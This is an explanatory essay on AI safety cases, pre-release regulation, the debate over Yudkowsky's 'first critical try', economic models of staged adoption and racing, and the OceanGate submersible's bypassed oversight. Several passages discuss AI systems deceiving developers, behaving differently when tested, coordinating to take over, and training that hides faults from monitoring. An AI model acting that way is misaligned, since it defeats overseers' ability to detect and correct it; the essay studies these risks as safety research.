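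A developer can assume that a model may try to do harm, and argue that safeguards around it, such as limited access, monitoring and human approval, would prevent that harm. Testers can check these safeguards by acting as a hostile model. Like lifeboats, the safeguards do not depend on predicting the cause of the trouble. However, a model that is more capable than the testers may find a way around the safeguards that the testers did not think of.

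Another reply is that a partial theory would still help. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* counts evidence about a model's internal workings as a kind that a safety case can use. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends that researchers borrow high-reliability organisations' preoccupation with failure and produce evidence that a danger is absent, instead of relying on not having found it. This standard is sensible but very hard to meet for a general-purpose model.

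Supporters of *Affirmative safety* could also accept the objection and conclude that a developer who cannot make the safety case should not release the model. For now, a safety case can make a lab's assumptions explicit so that outsiders can challenge them, but it cannot justify a failure rate as low as the one in a billion that Butler and Finelli considered.

### What governments require before release

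Britain forbids companies to run an offshore platform until the regulator has accepted the platform's safety case. Neither the European Union nor California has a requirement this strict for AI.

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, with additional duties for the most capable models. A voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, offers one way to meet these duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter must decide in advance how much risk they will accept from dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. They then assess each model, usually with help from outside evaluators, and send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the release. The report resembles a safety case, but the company can release the model without waiting for the office to approve the report. Companies that do not sign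 have to show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. The law covers models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, a threshold also used in a 2023 US executive order. Kelts and Sharma warned at the time that developers might later build equally capable models with less computing power, which such a threshold would miss.

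The federal government's position is less clear. An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, which makes it hard for outsiders to know what a model must do to pass.

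## When the first serious failure cannot be undone

Safety engineers learned much of what they know from inquiries into disasters such as Piper Alpha. Some AI researchers think the worst failure of a very capable AI system would leave nobody able to hold an inquiry. Safe iteration requires, among other things, that a company can reverse its failures, and it could not reverse this one by rolling back the system.

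### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has studied the dangers of advanced AI for about two decades. His essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) is about alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. It focuses on artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Scientists usually solve hard problems by trying ideas until one works, and Yudkowsky thinks they could solve alignment that way if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

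Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that AI developers will get to retry after a serious failure. In "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities," he argues that they will at some point run a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. He calls this the "first critical try," meaning the first attempt where failure would rule out another. He would accept a powerful system with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thinks current methods fall far short of even that low standard.

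Developers can study weaker systems first, but Yudkowsky expects that much of what they learn will not apply to stronger ones. They cannot let a system do lethal things and then correct it, so they have to train it in safe conditions and hope that its good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. A more intelligent system also has options that a weaker one lacked, so a problem that developers have fixed may return.

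Other problems may not appear in weaker systems at all. His example is a system that behaves well in order to deceive its developers. He guesses that about half of the problems superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) will bring would first appear after this one, when systems had already begun to deceive the people studying them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky does not think developers can stay with weak systems. He estimated that within two years of the leading developer gaining the ability to destroy the world, five others would have it too.

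### Three projects that had one chance

On 4 May 2026 Yudkowsky published *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), in which he illustrates the argument with older projects.

NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when engineers began to worry about its battery. The lander could accept new software by radio, so in November 1982 they sent an update to stop the battery from discharging too far. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive anything, including a correction. NASA never regained contact. An AI lab likewise relies on being able to shut down or retrain a model to correct a failure, and a capable model with the wrong goals could have a reason to disable that ability.

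Mars Observer, an $813 million probe, left Earth in September 1992. NASA lost contact eleven months later, three days before the probe was due to enter Mars orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up in the pipes during the flight, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA's engineers understood the chemistry, had experience of earlier probes, and could test parts in a vacuum chamber, but none of this reproduced eleven months without gravity.

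France began building the Maginot Line, a chain of border forts, in 1929 to prevent a sudden German victory. The planners left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they expected an army to need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through it. In May 1940 the Germans got through faster, and France fell. Yudkowsky uses this case to argue against people who are reassured by the prospect of gradual AI progress. The German battalions also crossed the border one after another, but France had no time to rebuild its forts between one crossing and the next.

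Readers of the post challenged these examples. One pointed out that the fault in the Viking update was an ordinary mistake that more careful checks on Earth could have caught. Others said the Maginot Line did part of its job, because it was meant to push a German attack north into Belgium and the Netherlands. Germany also had only one chance in 1940, and its plan worked, so having one try doesn't by itself make failure likely.

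Yudkowsky also chose examples of projects that failed. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a separate analysis of first critical tries, cites the Moon landing as one that succeeded. Engineers usually succeed on a first critical try by working on similar problems at lower stakes until they have good reason to be confident. Yudkowsky replies that good engineers attempt only what established science implies should work. An aerospace engineer asked for a contagious virus that stops ageing would refuse, because nobody has a good enough theory of what such a virus would look like. Yudkowsky thinks AI developers understand their systems less well than biologists understand ageing.

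### When testing to destruction works

Rocket engineers often expect early tests to fail. In April 2023, SpaceX's uncrewed Starship rocket blew up before reaching orbit. The failure damaged property, including the launch pad, but early reports showed no injuries. Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that someone whose first prototype does this may be a great rocket company CEO but is "not qualified to run an AGI company", and added that no other human was either.

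Paul Graham, the investor who urges founders to release early, replied that the trade-off between risks was totally different in the two cases. Yudkowsky agreed that SpaceX had no reason to aim for a perfect first launch. He had meant that a species able to get superintelligence right on the first try would also get much easier things, such as rockets, right on the first try. He conceded that he had put it badly.

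Testing to destruction suited Starship because SpaceX could lose a rocket and build another, and the next launch would face the same physics. The failures also happened in real flights, so they taught the company about what it cared about. The Federal Aviation Administration had some control over the pace as well, and grounded Starship until investigators had examined the failure. If a rocket had carried passengers, or if a single explosion could have ended spaceflight, the same method would have been indefensible.

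The explosion is weak evidence about how hard it is to succeed on the first try, because SpaceX was not trying very hard to avoid failure. One critic of the tweet argued that the launch showed only that a flawless first flight would have cost more, perhaps 10% more. AI developers could probably bear an extra 10% to get the first critical try right. If it cost ten times as much, they would need a political solution, because a company that paid that much would fall behind its rivals. The critic also noted that engineers who must succeed at the first launch can still run as many smaller experiments as they like.

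### Learning before the critical try

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the practice of training chatbots on people's ratings, agreed in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that developers must succeed the first time they run a system that could kill everyone. But he rejected the claim that they can learn nothing about alignment before then, and he accused Yudkowsky of often conflating the two claims.

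In the 2026 post, Yudkowsky denies making the second claim. He writes that Mars Observer might have failed much sooner without the lessons of earlier probes, and that those lessons were still not enough. One commenter defended him with an analogy. If someone asks whether a painter will sell enough pictures to cover the rent, it is true that selling pictures brings in money, but that does not answer the question. Another reader went back to *AGI Ruin* and called Christiano's wording a mild exaggeration. The essay accepts that developers can gather information beforehand, but it is extremely negative about how much that information will help.

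Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described the dispute as one about how much of what developers learn from weaker systems will transfer to stronger ones. He did not think Yudkowsky's historical examples could settle that question.

### A worked example

Suppose the first AI system able to take over will have ten possible faults, any one of which would be fatal if it remained. Beforehand, the lab makes 1,000 tries with weaker systems. Any fault that weaker systems can show appears in 1% of tries. The chance that every try misses such a fault is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000, so the lab will almost certainly find all the faults that weaker systems can show.

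Let t be the chance that a given fault both appears in the weaker systems and has a fix that still works in the stronger one. If there are ten such faults and they are independent, the lab survives its first critical try with probability t¹⁰.

The lab might also have safeguards outside the system, such as monitoring, that stop nine out of ten remaining faults from causing fatal harm. Each fault then causes fatal harm with probability 0.1 × (1 − t), and the chance of survival rises to (1 − 0.1 × (1 − t))¹⁰.

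| Chance that a lesson transfers (t) | Survival without safeguards | Survival with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 99% |
| 90% | 35% | 90% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 60% |

The lab makes 1,000 tries in every row. Another 1,000 would hardly change the figures, because the lab has already found nearly every fault that appears in weaker systems. The result depends on how many faults do not appear in those systems and how many fixes stop working.

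These numbers are invented, and some of the assumptions favour the pessimists. With two fatal faults instead of ten, 90% transfer would give an 81% chance of survival without safeguards. If the ten lessons all held or all failed together, the chance would be 90%. However, the safeguards column assumes that monitoring works as well against the stronger system as it did against the weaker ones, which is also an assumption about transfer.

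### Arguments about how much transfers

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, accepts that conditions in which mistakes can kill everyone differ from those in which they can't, but he argues that the two may still be alike in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The commenter who made the comparison with the painter's rent answered that, on a view like Yudkowsky's, a single important difference would probably be fatal. Shlegeris's optimism would then require either that important differences are unlikely or that it takes many of them to cause disaster.

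Christiano's case rests on how developers build AI. He sees nothing in foreseeable methods that would require a leap from low to high intelligence, because systems improve gradually while developers keep training them. Training also rewards systems for doing impressive things, so he doubts that one could hide its abilities until it was ready to strike. He expects that before any system can invent a decisive technology, people will have seen other systems do something slightly less impressive.

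Christiano also thinks that researchers can study deception in advance. Yudkowsky worries about the problems that deception would hide, but Christiano replies that these don't change the overall odds much. He argues that if researchers fail to solve deception, it kills them before those problems matter, and if they succeed, they can see the problems and work on them.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak makes a related objection in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), which discusses a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Barak argues that the book assumes a sharp threshold between superintelligent AI and AI that is not. OpenAI, where Barak has worked, also describes progress as continuous. Yudkowsky's reply about the Ardennes applies here, but it depends on how fast AI advances. Gradual change helps if people can respond between steps, and neither side knows how long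 they will have.

Sam Marks, an alignment researcher, complained in 2022 that the phrase "first critical try" makes earlier trial and error seem less important. In a comment on the 2026 post, he argued instead that each new level of capability brings some chance of irreversible catastrophe, which developers can lower substantially by using weaker models well. They can study alignment on those models and use them to strengthen the world's defences and do safety research. How much this helps depends on how long developers have with the weaker models, how seriously they do the work, and how closely those models resemble the next ones.

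Yudkowsky expects poor transfer mainly because a system able to take over has different incentives from one that cannot. Lending someone ten dollars is a poor test of whether you can trust them with a billion, even if they have not changed, because an intelligent person knows which sum is worth stealing.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, develops this point in another comment. He treats "first" as a matter of degree. If ten identical space capsules have carried astronauts safely, the eleventh flight is barely a first try, even with a new crew. A new AI model differs far more from its predecessor, since developers usually combine many changes at once. It may also be able to tell a test from real use and behave differently in each. Kokotajlo asks readers to imagine a spacecraft with a hidden software switch that is on during every test and off whenever astronauts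 are aboard. Its engineers cannot read the code that depends on the switch.

The same worry applies to the compromise of giving AI more responsibility step by step. Yudkowsky and Soares compare testing a weaker AI to making a colleague the pretend dictator of a town to learn how he would rule a country. An alignment researcher objected that the real process would have many more stages. An AI might run the equivalent of a town, then a province, before anyone let it run a country, and it would have to hide its intentions perfectly at every stage. The researcher thought the process might still end in disaster, but only after developers had missed many chances to see it coming.

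### Problems that iteration hides

Gradual steps help only if developers can see what went wrong at each one. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argues that iteration often removes the signs of a problem without fixing it. He describes a software executive who pays programmers a bonus when fewer error messages reach the company's dashboard. The programmers soon start writing software that fails without reporting an error, so the dashboard improves but customers are no better off.

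He thinks the training method that Christiano helped develop, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has the same flaw. People rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers that people rate highly. This will correct some faults, but people consistently overlook some kinds of mistake, so the training also favours those mistakes. This can happen even if the model isn't very capable and has no intention to deceive.

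People may also not know which question to ask. In one of Wentworth's examples, a man gets an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, finds that it works perfectly, and puts the plans online. He never asked whether someone could turn the generator into a bomb, and building and testing more versions would not have raised the question. Some harms also appear too slowly for a test to catch. Lead made petrol engines run better, and its harm to people became clear only after decades of large-scale use.

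Wentworth concludes that safety researchers should concentrate on the cases where iteration fails, because companies already have reasons to fix the faults that customers notice. A critic answered that iteration can partly work. In the critic's view, training on human ratings fixes some problems and hides others, and it could still fix enough for people to survive. Wentworth accepts that such cases are possible but thinks they are rare.

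Christiano agrees with part of this. He expects companies to be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary experience will not force them to solve it in time. He thinks this makes the problem much harder for institutions but only somewhat harder for science. It also seriously limits what a lab can learn about alignment from the startup loop. If users are happy with a model, a lab that measures usage will see no reason to change it, regardless of what the model would do with more power.

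Another commenter expects labs to notice many problems but handle them badly. A lab sees a failure and does too little to understand it. It needs the model for its products, so it applies a patch that makes the failure rarer but harder to detect, and then trains a more capable model. The commenter thinks labs already do this.

### How many critical tries there are

Carlsmith makes the idea of a critical try more precise, and less alarming in itself, by arguing that such a try is dangerous only if there is a real chance of failing it. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try, since the water might be poisoned and the drinker could not learn from the mistake. People don't worry about this because poison is so unlikely.

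He then asks when AI would reach this point. His answer uses the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, which is roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if one tried. Until AI systems have it, people are safe because the systems could not take over. Afterwards, people are safe only if the systems choose not to. Carlsmith distinguishes four types:

| Type of advantage | Who could take over | Prospects of preventing it |
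|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI system, without help from others | Realistic, and worth working towards |
| Coordination | A group of AI systems acting together | Harder, because people may need some AI systems to keep others in check |
| Short-term correlation | Many AI systems that seek power separately within a short period | Harder still, because stopping them from communicating is not enough |
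| Long-term correlation | Many AI systems that seek power separately over a long period | Easier than the short-term type, because people have longer to notice and correct each attempt |

Yudkowsky's essay mostly describes the unilateral type. Carlsmith thinks people could prevent it by spreading power widely and improving defences as AI improves, so that no single system could defeat everyone else. But those defences may themselves consist of AI. For example, a bank might need one superintelligent system to protect it from another. If those two systems and others like them cooperated, they would have a decisive strategic advantage. Carlsmith suggests research into preventing AI systems from coordinating, such as by denying them private channels, but expects this to become difficult with highly superintelligent systems.

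There may also be more than one critical try. Greenblatt lists several moments that might count, including the first time AI systems could take over if they all conspired. He thinks most of the danger lies in handing safety research over to AI systems that then have to do it well. Kokotajlo expects a series of such handovers, in which each generation of AI builds the next. He would give a single try about a two-thirds chance of success if the only other difficulty were ordinary overconfidence. At those odds, the chance that at least one of two independent tries failed would be 1 − (2/3)², or 56%. He puts the chance of failure at 80% or 90% if labs race ahead on their present plans, but says he has no careful way of calculating it.

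His remedies follow from his definitions. Developers can make a try less of a first by testing the system in realistic conditions, provided it cannot tell that it is being tested. They can make a try less critical by adding independent safeguards and monitoring, and even by offering AI systems payment for cooperating, so that a system with the wrong goals cannot do irreparable damage. Both remedies are ordinary safety engineering, and they could make the problem one that developers can handle through iteration.

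### AI as normal technology

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the debate starts from a false picture of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but over decades. They consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent, and expect people and organisations to remain in control.

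They argue that institutions make a first critical try unlikely, because nobody would let an AI system make important decisions until it had proved reliable in less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it more power.

Narayanan and Kapoor call deception by AI systems "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI to look for signs of deception. If deception still gets through, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on defences outside the model, such as better cybersecurity and protection for critical infrastructure, which would also help against criminals who use AI. They prefer this kind of resilience to restricting advanced AI to a few companies, which would concentrate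 power and let one failure spread widely.

"AI as Normal Technology" describes catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the risk is zero. It compares this risk to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. That figure reflected incomplete measurements, and further observation resolved the uncertainty. Similarly, research could show whether the assumptions behind an AI catastrophe are true. The comparison is fair, but astronomers could observe the asteroid without increasing the danger, while some of the evidence about advanced AI may be available only from building it.

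One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples also illustrates the problem of transfer, because the system passed its early tests for a reason that did not hold in use. The health software company Epic sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly predicting sepsis from the treatment for it. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why hospitals and other cautious organisations adopt AI slowly.

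Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is less convincing where a lab uses its own model to build the next one. Hospitals can stop using a bad tool, and they answer to regulators and patients. The lab is both the developer and the customer, and it may have competitive reasons to accept less proof than a hospital would. Yudkowsky also disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about how capable AI will become, and if it never approaches superintelligence, much of his argument no longer applies.

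### Evidence on the disputed premises

The history of AI progress supports Christiano's view that change is gradual. He notes that Yudkowsky expected advanced AI to come from a small group, whereas a large industry is building it, and thinks Yudkowsky would have lost many bets over the preceding decade to people with views like Christiano's. The worked example depends on whether a fix for one model will keep working on much more capable ones, and evidence about how abilities grow doesn't show that it will.

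Labs could collect more direct evidence by recording how well their fixes work from one model to the next. One participant in the debate said he would become more hopeful if current models almost never lied in their reasoning or deleted a user's code by mistake, since labs say they can control such faults. Another warned, as Wentworth did, that aiming for a score of zero might only teach models to fail where nobody is measuring. A researcher could test whether a fix removes a fault or only hides it by training the fault into a model on purpose, applying the usual fix, and checking by some independent method whether the fault had gone.

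Experiments can also test the claim that AI systems behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they are reassured that testers found it and now look for it routinely. Kokotajlo would ask how much the testers missed. He places much of his remaining hope in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, because it might catch a problem before it is too late to correct.

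There is less evidence about whether labs would slow down if their tests went badly. In several war games that the AI Futures Project ran, the players representing AI systems told their chief executives that they could not reliably align the next generation and needed more time. The chief executives overruled them, citing competitors. The organizers already feared that outcome, and real chief executives would face lawyers, employees and governments as well as rivals.

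## Economic models of releasing in order to learn

Economists have modeled how quickly a society should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. The pace they recommend depends heavily on whether people learn about the harm by waiting or by using the technology.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling technology. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its effects to say what to change. By the time they know, changing it is slow and expensive. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908 people could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Once those problems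 were obvious, too many other things depended on the car to change it easily.

Collingridge thought trying to predict such effects was hopeless, so he advised people to prefer decisions they could easily correct, meaning ones where they could discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and fix it before it did much damage. A staged rollout of a website meets much the same conditions.

Croy objects that it costs money to keep a decision easy to correct, and that nobody can judge how much to spend without some idea of how bad the mistakes might be. A car maker who could not foresee air pollution in 1908 could not have budgeted for monitoring it. For urgent problems, such as finding a cure for AIDS, a faster and less flexible approach may be reasonable. Economists avoid the objection about spending by assigning a probability and a cost to the harm, but Collingridge thought nobody could know these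 early on.

### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, published the basic economic argument for waiting. A developer who builds on wild land cannot restore it, but one who waits can still build next year. If the developer expects to learn something important in the meantime, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, which economists call option value.

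Suppose a new technology would benefit society by £10 million a year if everyone used it. There is a 20% chance that it is harmful, in which case it would also do £40 million of damage a year. If fewer people use it, the benefits and damage shrink in proportion. The technology will be useful for two years, and nobody can take it away from people who already have it.

A year of full use is worth £2 million on average (10 − 0.2 × 40), so releasing the technology to everyone at once is worth £4 million over the two years.

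Now suppose researchers will find out within a year whether the technology is harmful, even if nobody uses it. Society can wait a year and then release the technology only if it is safe, which is worth £8 million (0.8 × 10). Waiting without learning would be worth only £2 million, so the option value is £6 million.

If people can learn about the harm only by using the technology, they learn nothing by waiting a year. Society could instead release it to 10% of people first. Suppose this is enough to reveal any harm. The first year is worth £0.2 million on average. In the second year, society has an 80% chance of gaining £10 million and a 20% chance of a £3 million net cost because the first users are left with a harmful technology. The expected total is £7.6 million (0.2 + 8 − 0.6), far better than waiting or releasing to everyone at once.

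### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. The damage is greater if the technology is more capable by then, and some sectors will be unable to switch back. For example, they suggest that schools might be unable to stop students using chatbots even after it became clear that chatbots harmed learning.

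In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, nobody knows whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes people more confident that it won't. People learn at the same rate however many sectors have adopted the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this simplification by arguing that people can gradually recognise many possible misuses without widespread adoption.

A sector should switch once its extra output this year exceeds the loss it risks by switching:

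extra output now > μ × λ × η × (loss if the sector cannot switch back)

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever happen, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it is going to happen, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The loss includes both the damage and the output that the old technology would have produced. As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and the new technology's lead grows, so more sectors should switch, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage.

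In their numerical example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, their formula implies that no sector should switch for about 18 years. About 3% of sectors should have switched after 20 years, 29% after 30 and 78% after 40. Adoption speeds up later because people are by then fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

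The wait is long partly because the model assumes that both technologies start out equally good, so a sector gives up almost nothing by waiting. A technology that started out clearly better would be worth adopting sooner.

Faster progress makes the best adoption path even slower, because a disaster would do more damage and because so much of the technology's value lies in the distant future that a short delay matters little. If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption on the best path takes almost 60 years. In sectors where the possible damage is small compared with output, faster progress instead makes the best path quicker.

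Private firms in the model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk of disaster falls. They call their work a first attempt and leave for later research the possibility that early adoption could teach people about the risks.

### Learning by use

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, examined that possibility in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). He calls Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing. In his two-period model, the chance that a harm comes to light in the first period equals the scale of use, from zero if nobody uses the technology to certainty if everyone does.

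Applying his assumption to the earlier example gives these values, in millions of pounds over two years:

| Share of people who get the technology in the first year | Value if society can withdraw it | Value if society cannot withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Two-thirds | 7.3 | 4.7 |
| Everyone | 10.0 | 4.0 |

If society can withdraw the technology, it should release it to everyone at once. Each extra user brings some benefit and makes it more likely that people will discover the harm in time to stop.

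This can hold even for a technology that society expects to be harmful on balance. If the chance of harm were 30%, a year of full use would lose £2 million on average, and a society that could learn nothing would never release it. Gans's reasoning still favours releasing it to everyone, because society can expect to gain £7 million in the second year by keeping the technology only if it is safe. If researchers could find out whether it was safe without releasing it, society would do better to wait and avoid the expected £2 million loss.

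If society cannot withdraw the technology, the best first release in the example goes to about two-thirds of people, which is more cautious than releasing it to everyone but much larger than a pilot.

The 10% release was worth £7.6 million when it was certain to reveal the harm, but it is worth only £2.7 million here, where its chance of doing so is one in ten. The case for starting small therefore depends on whether a small group of users can reveal the harm. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* presents Gans's argument to a wider audience and recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause. His formal model supports that advice only if the experiments reveal much more than their size suggests.

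Gans thinks lab learning works well when a product behaves in use much as it does in tests, as drugs and building materials often do, and less well when the effects depend on how people respond. For example, AI might discourage students by making their work harder to assess, but over time it might also give them personal tutoring. A laboratory could measure the direct effect and miss the broader one. A frontier model raises both kinds of question. Its developer can test in private whether it will help write malicious code, but not how millions of students will change their habits.

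He also recommends funding several different designs for AI. If everyone has built on the dominant design by the time its harms appear, there may be nothing safer to switch to, as in Collingridge's example of the car.

### Combining the two kinds of learning

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both by use and by waiting. In their model, a developer can expand a technology but cannot shrink it, and may ignore some of the harm to others. They propose that a regulator cap how far the developer may expand in each period and adjust the cap as information arrives. They prove that this gives society the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know how the developer learns or how much harm it ignores. The cap restrains a reckless developer, and if a developer inclined to take too much risk chooses to expand more slowly than the cap allows, its caution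 also benefits society.

Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because continued scaling has taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. But a good safety record is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters, as the Nimrod's 30 years of flying showed. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be and who should set them.

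Lessons may also go out of date. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), safety knowledge loses value as AI becomes more capable, and the fraction that survives a capability gain of ΔF is:

e^(−d × ΔF)

The parameter d measures how badly the knowledge transfers. If d is about 0.69, half the knowledge survives one unit of progress and an eighth survives three. Early research protects more of the path but loses more of its value before the most capable models arrive. Waiting may make the research more productive, because stronger models can help with it, but it leaves the earlier stages exposed. Doing all the safety research first is therefore not always best. The dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano is largely about the size of d.

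### Rival developers

A single careful planner can wait for information, but a company may lose its lead by waiting. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to develop their technology while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits.

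If that risk is low compared with the profits from getting ahead, the firms cannot sustain a slower pace. If it is high enough, a firm would rather slow down than race forever, even if its rival never slows. At levels in between, either racing or restraint can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

In one of their examples, which falls in the middle range, two firms that start level each earn 0.40 in the model's units if both keep pace with safety research, and about 0.345 if both race. But a firm slightly ahead that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns only about 0.340. Both firms would prefer that they both slow down, but neither gains by doing so alone.

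Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that sees its rival's new models only after release gives the rival time to build a lead before anyone responds. At intermediate risk, the firms can sustain restraint only if the delay between developing a model and releasing it is short enough. Competitors can therefore learn from a release how far a lab has got, and the lab can learn how its model fails.

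Their earlier *Racing to Ruin* (2026) assumes that the danger comes from developing the technology, not using it, so keeping a model from the public does not reduce the danger. A firm that stops cannot start again. If each firm has too little trust that its rival is rational enough to stop, both continue until disaster strikes.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, where more time for safety research makes deployment less dangerous. The states deploy earlier than is best for society, even if each takes into account the risk of its own ruin.

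People may be less calculating than the firms in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, without knowing when the game would end. Those who fell behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Although this result comes from a game, it suggests that a lab's caution may depend on its position in the race as well as its view of the risk.

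### What the models leave out

Gans assumes that a small release can do only a little harm. This is reasonable if the harm falls on users, but one person with a dangerous model could injure thousands of people who never chose to use it. Suppose in the earlier example that a harmful technology does the full £40 million of damage a year even when only 10% of people have it. The small release that was worth £7.6 million would then lose £6.8 million on average, because society would get a tenth of the benefit but face the full risk.

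The planners in these models also act on what they learn. If a developer releases the technology to 10% of people, discovers that it is harmful, and expands anyway, the small release is worth only £2.2 million, barely more than waiting a year and learning nothing. A developer that earns money from the product may have a reason to dismiss the evidence of harm.

The calculation also requires a second year in which someone can use the lesson. If a failure at the first critical try killed everyone, the information it produced would be worthless. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that their way of weighing damage against output may not hold for risks to human existence. Fudenberg and Koh include a disaster that ends all future profits, but safety research in their model advances at a fixed speed, so nothing the firms release can help them avoid the disaster.

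## Founders who bypassed outside checks at OceanGate and Theranos

The economic case for releasing a technology gradually depends on someone acting on what early users reveal. OceanGate took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible called Titan. In July 2022 its sensors recorded serious damage to the hull, and the company kept diving until the hull collapsed and killed five people. Theranos, a blood-testing company, kept giving patients results after its own quality checks became erratic. The founders of both companies had avoided outside reviewers who could have stopped them.

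### An unclassed hull

Stockton Rush co-founded OceanGate in 2009 and became its chief executive in 2013. He wanted to carry five people to great depths without a purpose-built support ship. Titan's hull was therefore a cylinder of carbon fibre, which is much lighter than steel or titanium, with a titanium dome at each end.

Owners of deep-diving submersibles normally hire a classification society, an independent body that reviews the plans, watches the important tests and inspects the craft regularly. *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, lists nine other submersibles that could reach 4,000 metres, all of which came under a classification society or a military standard. OceanGate planned to have Titan classed too, but Rush decided it would take too long and gave up the plan in 2018.

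By then Rush had reason to want a second opinion. A contractor had predicted from a stress analysis that the carbon-fibre cylinder would hold to a depth of about 13,200 metres. In June 2016 a one-third-scale model imploded at about 4,200 metres, not much deeper than the Titanic wreck, which lies at about 3,840 metres.

### The warnings of 2018 and 2019

In January 2018 David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, inspected the first full-size hull. He reported that offcuts from its ends had visible pores and signs of delamination (separating layers). Rush met him on 19 January and recorded the conversation. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), Rush said Lochridge's idea of the correct method was "fundamentally opposite of the approach that I want to take". OceanGate dismissed Lochridge four days later.

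Lochridge filed a whistleblower complaint with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), but eventually dropped it after OceanGate sued him. OSHA had not investigated the complaint promptly or coordinated properly with the U.S. Coast Guard, which thinks early intervention might have made OceanGate follow the rules or abandon its Titanic trips.

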